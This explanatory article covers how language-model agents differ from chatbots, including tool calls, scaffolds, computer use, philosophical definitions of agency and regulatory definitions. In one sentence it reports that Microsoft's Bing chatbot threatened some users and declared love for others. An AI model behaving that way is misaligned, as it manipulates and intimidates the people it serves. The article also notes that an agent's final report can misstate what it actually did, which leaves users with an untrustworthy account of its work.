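# AI agents: what they are, how they differ from generative models, and how much computer work they can do

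## What is the difference between a model that generates and a system that acts?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or code in response to an input. The best-known kind is the language model, which outputs text piece by piece and underlies chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An AI agent is a system in which such a model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, which other software carries out, and receiving the results. Researchers, companies and regulators define agents differently, but most of their definitions include some power to affect things outside the conversation. For example, a chatbot asked to cancel a subscription writes a cancellation letter, whereas an agent with access to the account can cancel the subscription itself.

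The agent's actions start out as generated text too, so the difference has to lie in what happens to the text afterwards.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (usually tens of thousands of them, or more) as the next one. For a text of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the output is

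P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

a list of numbers that add up to 1. After the words "Can we move the meeting to", a model might give "Friday" a probability of 0.3, "next" 0.15 and "purple" almost nothing (the figures are invented). The probabilities come out of a very large calculation on billions of stored numbers, the weights. Developers set the weights in training, and in ordinary use they stay fixed.

One such calculation yields one token. To get a whole answer, a program around the model draws a token from the list, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

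P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The same question can get different answers because each token is drawn at random. In the product form, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so once "Friday" is in the text, the rest of the message will tend to be about Friday.

This procedure only produces text. According to OpenAI's March 2023 announcement *ChatGPT plugins*, language models without additions can only "emit text", and if the text contains useful instructions, another process has to follow them.

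A person can act on the text a model generates, and so can a program if the text is in a form it can parse. That form is usually a tool call, which is structured output that names an operation and fills in its details. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gives an example. The developer gives the model a description of a function, `get_current_temperature`, and a user asks about the temperature in Paris. The model outputs, token by token, the function's name and the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius". This output doesn't look up the temperature. The developer's code has to read the call, run the function and add the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a sentence saying that it is 22°C in Paris. The function in the example is a dummy that returns 22 whatever the weather, but the model's answer presents the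 number as fact because the model has no other information about the temperature.

Companies that sell models describe the same division of labour, in which the model requests an action and other software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Computer use* warns developers that a request to click or type gets the status "completed" as soon as the model has finished generating it, even though the developer's software still has to perform the action. Google's *Computer use* likewise describes the model's output as a "suggested" click or keystroke. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the result of the action then goes back into the sequence as the next tokens, and generation continues from there.

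The terms for this exchange are older than language models. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as a calendar, a browser or a folder of code. An action is an operation the software performs in the environment based on the model's output. An observation is the information that comes back, such as a temperature, an error message or a picture of the screen. The software that runs the tool calls and returns the results is called a scaffold or harness.

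### One request, worked twice

Take an invented but ordinary request: "Move my Thursday meeting and tell the others."

A chatbot without tools has only that sentence to work from. It can draft a message: "Hi all, I need to move Thursday's meeting. Would Friday at 10 work for you?" Friday at 10 is a guess, because the chatbot has no access to anyone's calendar. To move the meeting, the person still has to open the calendar, notice that a colleague named Tom is busy then, find another time, correct the draft, change the calendar entry and email the message.

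Now suppose a developer connects the same model to a calendar and an email account through four tools: one reads calendar entries, one checks when people are free, one changes an entry and one sends a message. A run might go like this.

| Step | Observation (what comes back to the model) | Action (what the model outputs and the scaffold carries out) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, with descriptions of the four tools | Read the user's entries for Thursday |
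| 2 | One meeting: budget review at 2 p.m. with Priya, Tom and Lena | Check whether all four people are free on Friday at 10 a.m. |
| 3 | Tom has another meeting at that time | Check Friday afternoon |
| 4 | All four are free at 3 p.m. | Change the entry to Friday at 3 p.m. |
| 5 | The calendar confirms the new time | Email Priya, Tom and Lena about the change |
| 6 | The mail server accepts the message | No tool call: a closing note tells the user the new time |

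Step 3 is the decisive step in the second run. The request didn't mention the clash, and careful wording would not have revealed it. The system learned of it from the environment, and the next action depended on it. Anthropic's documentation gives a smaller example of this dependence. When a user asks about the local weather, Claude first outputs a call for the user's location, and it can fill in the call for the weather only after "San Francisco, CA" has come back.

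The system made five tool calls from one sentence, with no further input from the user. That is convenient when every step is right. But if there had been two Thursday meetings and the model had picked the wrong one at step 2, the mistake would have carried through to the calendar and the email without anyone reviewing a draft.

The five calls also differ in their effects. The first three only read information, so the user could repeat them without consequence, while the last two make changes that persist. A bad draft in a chat window wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but a mistaken email has already reached three people. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how a stray click stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage while the company was recording demonstrations of Claude operating a computer in October 2024. Some writers treat this ability to change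 things as what makes a system an agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes a system's agentic character to its ability to act and so modify the state of its environment. By that test, a chatbot that only looks things up on the web is a doubtful case.

A chatbot relies on its user to do by hand what a scaffold does for an agent. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it published a sample conversation about a piece of faulty code. The chatbot suggests a line to add and asks what happens when the code runs, which it can't find out itself. The user has to paste in the line, run the program and report the result. Feedback from the environment can therefore reach a chatbot too, but only as fast as the user can copy and paste, and only as much of it as the user bothers to pass on.

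The closing note to the user in step 6 is generated text, like the rest of the model's output, and it can be wrong about what happened. OpenAI therefore advises developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely on the final answer alone. A newer version of the guide includes a small example in which the model fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and separate code then reads the web page to check whether the badge exists before reporting success.

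### The same weights in both roles

Both runs above could use the same model weights. They differ in the list of tools in the prompt and in whether software carries out the model's calls. A developer can switch between the two with a single setting. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the `tool_choice` option, which makes the model respond as though it had no tools when set to "none". In Hugging Face's Paris example, the same model takes both roles within a few seconds, first outputting a function call and then chatting about the weather.

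"Generative" describes how a model produces output, and "agentic" describes what a surrounding system does with that output. An agent built on a language model still generates output at every step, so the two terms are poor names for separate kinds of model.

Not every generative model makes a usable agent. An image generator that outputs only pictures can't write a tool call, and a language model without suitable training may write calls that no software can parse. Training helps a good deal. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories (full records of attempts at a task) that use Anthropic's standard tools, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. This training changes the model's weights, but the model still generates tokens and still serves as a chatbot.

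### Three routes to action

A scaffold can turn a model's output into effects in several ways, and they differ in how much of a computer they open up.

The tidiest route is the application programming interface (API), the set of operations that one program offers to others. The agent in the table works this way. Each call names an operation and supplies its details, as in OpenAI's example of a `send_email` function that takes a recipient and a body. This leaves little room for confusion, and the answer comes back as text, but someone has to build and connect each operation beforehand. If nobody has provided a function for changing a meeting's time, the agent cannot change it by this route.

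An agent has more freedom when the model can write a command or short program for the scaffold to execute. For example, one script can search twenty people's calendars for a shared free hour over two weeks, which might otherwise take dozens of separate calls. That freedom also means a faulty script can delete a folder, which is one reason to run such code on an isolated machine.

The third route is called computer use. The agent operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, as a person does. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action. In an example from OpenAI, the action is to click on a search box 405 pixels across and 157 down, then type *penguin*. The scaffold performs the action and sends a new screenshot. No one has to build a special connection to the program. In 2024, Anthropic described this as making the model fit the tools people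 already use, whereas developers had previously made tools to fit the model. Computer use was slow at first. Claude received the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared briefly. It also could not yet drag things with the mouse, as many people do to move a meeting in a calendar.

In practice, agents can combine these routes. A script can move the mouse, and for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI recommends having the model write code that operates the interface, so that one call can contain several clicks and a condition. In the badge example, the software gives the model the page's text and a list of its controls instead of a picture. The graphical route still matters most for whether agents can do anything a person does on a computer, because some programs have no other interface.

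### From text-only ChatGPT to built-in computer use

The first ChatGPT was only a language model, as Darous notes in a chronology of the product. It declined to answer questions about current topics, replying that it had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In March 2023, plugins connected the chatbot to outside services, a tool that ran Python code and a web browser. *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps* (2023) reported that the browser could only fetch information and would not submit forms or carry out transactions.

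Anthropic made screen control available to developers on 22 October 2024, as announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, but acknowledged that the feature was experimental and error-prone. According to Darous, ChatGPT gained access to a much wider range of applications through APIs in June 2025, when it began supporting the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs.

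Companies used to sell separate models for operating a screen, which may have encouraged the idea that agents run on a different kind of model. That practice faded in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presented the company's first general-purpose model with computer use built in, and a demonstration showed it sending emails and scheduling a calendar event by clicking on a browser page. By June, Google had also built computer use into its general model, having previously offered it only in a separate Gemini 2.5 model, as The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported. OpenAI shut down its specialised model, computer-use-preview, on 23 July, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*.

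OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company advertises it as the best model in the world for computer use, able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. But on the day of the launch, Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that having an AI operate the computer was still not a mainstream part of computer work for most people.

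## What did "agent" mean before language models, and does a language model qualify?

Researchers wanted to build software that carries out computer tasks for people long before ChatGPT. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, opens with an imagined digital assistant that spots an email accepting its owner's conference paper and starts looking into travel without being asked. Programmers already called such software an agent, though they couldn't agree on what the word meant. The survey cites a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for AI researchers.

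### Four definitions and a thermostat

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and changing them through effectors, such as a motor or a switch. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch for the heating. Almost anything else with an input and an output qualifies too. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 paper *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. This may not have troubled Russell and Norvig, who describe the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents (quoted in Franklin and Graesser, 1996).

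Wooldridge and Jennings asked for more. Even their "weak" notion of an agent has four properties:

- autonomy: the system runs without people stepping in directly, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives changes in its environment and responds in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

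The thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it doesn't communicate with anyone, and switching on the heating whenever the room gets cold isn't really initiative. The travel-planning assistant has all four properties. Many AI researchers used a stronger notion of an agent, as a system that designers describe or build in terms of knowledge, beliefs, intentions and even obligations.

Franklin and Graesser compared about ten definitions then in use, one of which excluded software by requiring action in the real world. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and that its actions affect what it senses later. Their test case was a payroll program, which has input and output but isn't an agent. Its output doesn't normally change its next input, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.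 A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects words as they are typed might pass. A thermostat passes because the heat it turns on changes the next temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accepted this as normal at the edges of a definition.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a more mathematical picture. The agent follows a policy π, which gives, for each observation o, the probability π(a | o) of taking each action a. After every action the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected total

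E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Heat if the room is below 20°C, otherwise don't" is a policy. If the reward is minus the number of degrees by which the room misses 20, it's a good one.

But an observer made up that reward to fit the thermostat's behaviour, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that every behaviour is optimal under some reward. If every action earns zero, for example, every policy is optimal. Even a broken thermostat stuck on 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill.

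Most of these definitions count the thermostat as an agent because they require a system to have a goal but put little weight on where the goal came from. Franklin and Graesser write of the agent's "own agenda", but they allow someone else to have designed that agenda in. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected to this in *Defining Agency* (2009), which sets three conditions for an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer doing so, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by norms that come from its own organisation.

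Their main example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards food. Its chemistry builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, it powers its own movement, and if it swims the wrong way for long enough it dies. Its movement can therefore succeed or fail for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone is watching. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but follow no norm, so they aren't actions. A kitten that its mother keeps warm has its needs met, but through the mother's actions rather than its own.

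A thermostat fits these conditions poorly. The householder sets its 20° norm, and the device carries on in the same way if the pipes freeze. An observer also has to decide whether the heater is part of the system. Barandiaran and colleagues think that leaving such decisions to observers leads to a regress, since the observer is an agent too and would need another observer to define its boundary. Their conditions also exclude any system that merely optimises a function someone else has fixed, which covers most of what AI researchers build. That is a serious drawback for a definition meant to be useful in AI, and they concede that theirs won't suit every legitimate use of the word.

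### Two ways to leave the thermostat out

Other philosophers and researchers have tried to define "agent" in a way that excludes thermostats but allows some machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked at how people best predict what a system will do. To take the intentional stance towards something is to credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act on them sensibly. People routinely do this with one another, as when they say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain.

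Wooldridge and Jennings note that the intentional stance, which explains a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, can be applied to more or less anything. They cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent but useless, because everyone knows how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose *simplest* consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes a thermostat, since one sentence about its mechanism is enough to predict everything it does. A chess program qualifies because it's far easier to predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win than by tracing its code.

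A drawback is that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much the observer knows about it. The more someone knows about a system, the less they need to attribute beliefs to it to predict its behavior, so a simple program might no longer count as an agent to someone who has read its source code. This matters less for very complex systems, because even a complete technical description is too unwieldy to use for prediction.

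*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of an agent that experiments can test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe may look as if it was chosen to stop the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

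Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

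so it should go right. Now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has found this out over repeated trials will go left. The same happens if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Its rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to, and that dependence is what the test looks for. Merely watching the mouse go right wouldn't reveal it. Someone has to change the consequences, let the mouse learn of the change and see whether the rule changes too.

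Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat by imagining that its heater is replaced with a cooler. The old thermostat would still switch the device on in a cold room, making the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But designers who had known about the swap would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes the test. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. Similarly, they judge that a reinforcement learning policy generally fails the test once it is frozen after training, while the training process passes.

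A bare language model, with fixed weights and no tools, is much like the thermostat in that it doesn't adapt when its outputs have different effects. Suppose it advises a household to turn the heating dial up, and an electrician then rewires the dial so that "up" means colder. Given the same prompt, the model assigns each token the same probability as before, because the rewiring changes neither the prompt nor the weights. If we include the training process, there is some adaptation, since a different scoring rule would have produced different weights. But in the first and longest phase of training, developers score the model on predicting existing text, which its guesses don't change. The process therefore adapts to whatever lowers prediction error and not to anything that happens in the household.

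Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because a person can be told that the consequences have changed. A language model can be told this too. If the prompt adds "the dial now works backwards", a capable model will recommend turning the dial down. Its function from prompts to probabilities hasn't changed, but its advice has, and for the right reason. In the previous section's calendar example, the scaffold supplied this kind of information automatically, and the system tried Friday afternoon after learning that Tom was busy in the morning. So a model in a loop with its environment has a much better claim to qualify as an agent than the weights alone, at least if a changed response to new information counts as a changed policy.

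### Is the model an agent on its own?

By Franklin and Graesser's definition, a single run of a language model resembles the payroll program because it takes in text, outputs a list of probabilities, and stops. Generating a whole answer differs slightly because each token becomes part of the next input, but the only environment this affects is the text itself. It's also hard to say what the model's "own agenda" would be.

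*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, argues that a model trained only to predict text can produce characters with goals without having an agenda of its own. The essay compares such a model to the laws of physics, which apply to both a bird and a rock, though only the bird has goals. Similarly, the model's rule for the next token can produce a character with a plan, a rival with the opposite plan or a passage about the weather. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. The characters may behave like agents, but they are short-lived. One story can contain several, and all of them can vanish when the scene changes. The model will also generate a villain's scheme and then the blunder that ruins it, if such stories usually go that way.

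janus gives the general point a grand name, the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursued with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. What a model is good at therefore reveals little about what it is aiming for. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom the essay quotes, had compared GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, to a "chameleon" that can take the shape of many different agents.

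Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds make a similar case in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick with it, but the chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without having picked anything. When the person gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the person has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that the chatbot's character is likewise a range of possible characters, rather than a single settled one, and that this range narrows as the conversation goes on.

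The game proves a bit less than it seems to, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because the chatbot could write the object down in a hidden note at the start. The text would then record a commitment even if the weights held none. They conclude that a chatbot acts but doesn't act "for itself", and that the simulator underneath has no agency at all. They add that once a role-playing chatbot can affect the world through tools such as email, the difference between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so begins to look "a little moot".

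The case for agency starts from the same fact, that models learn to imitate writers. Writers have beliefs and goals, and Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a good predictor has to keep track of them. Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without identifying the authors.

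The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the model's articles mostly didn't mix the two sets. About 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believed everything. By the fifth statement of an article, a simple readout of the model's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the output by setting this state to its average for A articles, which made the model produce A statements 89% of the time.

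Andreas describes a similar result with real text, from a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the model had never seen the ratings. Forcing the unit to its highest or lowest value made the model write praise or complaints.

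So a model can hold something like a writer's intention that steers what it writes. This is evidence that the model has the parts of an agent, which is all Andreas claims. Andreas says the toy model as a whole is "clearly not" an agent, since it doesn't keep the same beliefs from one article to the next. Andreas proposes that such models can serve as building blocks for systems that do act on goals, and agents built since then show that they can.

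Both arguments are about models trained only to predict text. Developers now also train models by reward, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This weakens the case that *Simulators* makes. *Simulators* notes that the trained policy and the agent one observes tend to be the same thing in reinforcement learning but are distinct in a pure predictor. Reward training makes them less distinct, because the model then mostly plays one character, a helpful assistant. The effect can be incomplete. Shanahan and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had a friendly persona, threatened some users and declared its love for others in February 2023. Reward training strengthens Andreas's case, since a reward for finished tasks favours plans that work over plans that only read like something a competent person would write.

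Training with rewards does less to help a language model pass the stricter tests. The weights are frozen again once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues' verdict on learned policies still applies. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a reward is a clear example of a norm imposed from outside. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) similarly argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all. One objection is that something which behaves just like an agent ought to count as one. The paper replies that a courtroom recording and a witness can produce the same words, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. It adds that the resemblance fails in new situations, under hostile pressure and when objectives conflict. The courtroom comparison is weaker than it looks because a language model, unlike a recording, can answer a question nobody has asked before. People also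 break rules under pressure without ceasing to be agents.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues think these disputes persist because the question is incomplete. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

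They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables go into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. Ascribing a goal to a system requires some principle for ruling out empty goals, like the rock's. Observers can also disagree about adaptation, because one may count any change in output while another sees a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The household with the rewired dial had this disagreement. The calendar agent is an unchanging function if the boundary includes only the weights, but if it also includes the scaffold and the growing text, the agent is a system that changed its plan when it received the news about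 Tom.

Barandiaran and colleagues' paper, published 16 years earlier, contains a reply. It requires a system to produce its own boundary, as a bacterium produces its membrane, and bacteria had membranes long before anyone existed to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues leave out this requirement, which makes their conclusion easier to reach. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) accepts that accounts which model agents from outside may give different answers depending on the level of agency the observer assumes, and for that reason defines agency through a system's own mechanisms. The reply works better for bacteria than in general, because Barandiaran and colleagues admit that another of their conditions, that the agent be the active source of the interaction, still partly depends on how the modeller chooses to describe the system.

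If Abel and colleagues are right that agency depends on a frame of reference, there is still a right answer once the frame is chosen, just as there is for a passenger's speed once one decides whether to measure it against the train or the track. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and offer no formal proof of their claim, but they suggest that one way to choose is to prefer the frame that predicts and explains best. For someone who wants to know whether a computer task will get done, that frame includes the model, its scaffold and the accounts it can use. In that frame, the calendar system is an agent, whether or not it has goals of its own in Barandiaran's sense, but a bare language model isn't.

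## How do researchers, companies and regulators define AI agents today?

Most people who define "AI agent" today have a language model in mind, even when their definition doesn't mention one. They disagree about how much a system must do on its own to count as an agent, and some would set no minimum. The choice of definition determines which products researchers count and which systems a regulator's report covers.

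### Agency by degree

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined "agenticness" as how far a system can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) lists the four dimensions in this definition: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Planning a conference is a more complex goal than moving one meeting, and all the software in a company is a more complex environment than one tidy calendar. An agent scheduling a meeting needs adaptability when someone turns out to be busy. Independent execution is how far the agent gets before a person has to step in.

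Chan and colleagues proposed a different four in the same year, which Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, explain as follows:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective;
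- long-term planning: it works out an approach to a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step.

The words "as if" avoid the old dispute about whether a machine's goals are its own. Chan and colleagues' list differs from OpenAI's four dimensions mainly by including directness of impact. A program that plays a complicated strategy game could score high on all four of OpenAI's dimensions, but it would score lower on Chan and colleagues' list because it affects nothing outside the game.

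Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024. They found that all seven include autonomy, a goal and some effect on an environment (which they call efficacy). They added a fourth dimension, generality, which only some of the definitions hint at, and defined levels from 0 to 5 for each dimension.

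At level 2 of autonomy, a system handles a range of tasks while the person in charge stays ready to take over. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it works without oversight. At level 1 of goal complexity, a system pursues a single goal fairly directly. At level 4 it has to balance and order many subgoals, and at level 5 it can also generate its own goals. Generality ranges from mastering one game to performing every cognitive task that people do.

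Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the scores as a grid, which works out as

efficacy = impact + environment − 1.

Impact is 1 if constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment is 1 if simulated, 2 if "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people who act on its output, and 3 if physical. A system that can only observe scores 0 wherever it is. Their grades for four real systems were:

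| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools is one level above the plain chatbot on three scales and at the same level on the fourth. AlphaGo easily fits the older definitions of an agent, but it scores below the chatbot on everything except autonomy because it can only affect a game of Go. Results like these are hard to combine into a single measure of agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead draw each system as a four-cornered profile. They stress that the profile describes the whole system, so the same model can have a very different profile once a developer gives it other tools.

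The scheme's three environments don't fit some computer work well. An agent that sends an email through an API isn't in a simulation, doesn't move a physical object and doesn't need a person to carry out its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated environment and note that API calls let it affect the world more directly. A fourth environment, for software with real effects, would suit this work better.

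On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, something with no goal, or no way to influence its environment, isn't an agent. ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies because people act on its answers, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hedge by introducing their four examples as kinds of "AI agent or proto-agent".

### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy has attracted scales of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the one that car engineers use for automated driving, which runs from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), instead define five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to the rescheduled meeting, they might look like this:

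- operator: the user runs the task and calls on the agent for single steps, such as finding a free hour;
- collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work;
- consultant: the agent takes the lead and asks the user for preferences, such as Friday or Monday;
- approver: the agent does the work but needs the user's consent at certain points, such as before it sends the email;
- observer: the user can watch and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the task.

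Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from what the system is capable of. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before sending each email, or let a poor one run unsupervised.

France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the CIANum, also uses a scale with five levels. Darous describes the lowest as software that reproduces predefined rules and the highest as workflows in which no human takes part in the intermediate decisions. Darous considers the highest level a future prospect for agents built on today's models. That seems too cautious for short tasks, since the calendar agent made all its intermediate decisions without help. It makes more sense for a project lasting weeks, but the scale doesn't mention the length of the task, so it can't distinguish the two.

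Hugging Face's scale, which Darous recommends as a complement, measures how much control the model has over the program. A system reaches the lowest level when the model's output can direct a sequence of actions, and the highest when the system also coordinates workflows involving several agents. The scale has little to do with supervision, since an agent at the highest level could still need approval for everything it does.

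### Who decides the next step?

Companies that build agents tend to define them by the program's structure. In 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (quoted in Bent, 2025, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*).

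Suppose a shop automates its replies to customers. When an email arrives, the code prompts a language model to summarise the request, looks up the order number in a database, prompts the model to draft a reply and sends it. The model writes the whole reply, but the code determines each step. If the customer left out the order number, the lookup fails, and the program can recover only if its programmer foresaw the problem. An agent with access to the same database and mailbox could search the customer's earlier emails for the number, and write back to ask for it if that didn't work.

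Companies define agents slightly differently. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", according to Bent. Suppose the shop's model also labels each email as a complaint or an order, and the label determines which of two fixed procedures the code runs. The program seems to qualify as an agent under LangChain's definition, because the model has decided the control flow. Under Anthropic's definition, it is still a workflow, because a programmer set out both procedures in advance.

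The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly, as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The calendar agent ran in such a loop, which also meets Franklin and Graesser's old requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. Willison's definition is easier to check than "reasoning" or "autonomy" because someone with access to the code can see whether the loop is there. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that only reads web pages from one that makes payments.

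Marketing definitions are looser. Benthall and Clark report that the chipmaker NVIDIA describes agentic AI as AI that perceives, reasons, acts and learns. They think agentic AI is in practice a way of delivering software, comparable to renting it as an online service, in which the software takes several steps of action inside a company's business processes. They admit that an autonomous robot that collects unknown creatures from the deep sea would not be agentic AI in this business sense. Their definition describes what companies are buying fairly well. It describes the technology less well, because it would presumably exclude a program that fixes code on a hobbyist's laptop just because no business is involved.

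### What public bodies mean by the word

Official definitions tend to be broad. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page on the EU's AI law, reports wide agreement that an AI agent must be able to process input from its environment and act on that input in ways that may affect the environment, for example by issuing a function call. This definition would cover the shop's email program as well as anything that Anthropic calls an agent.

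Public bodies differ on whether an agent needs a language model. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. That definition excludes the robot vacuum cleaners that Darous gives as examples of agents from before the chatbot era, as well as AlphaGo. The same document cites a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines "agent" far more broadly as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its objectives.

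The Commission says only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots. It says it can't be more precise because the term "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use it for different kinds of software.

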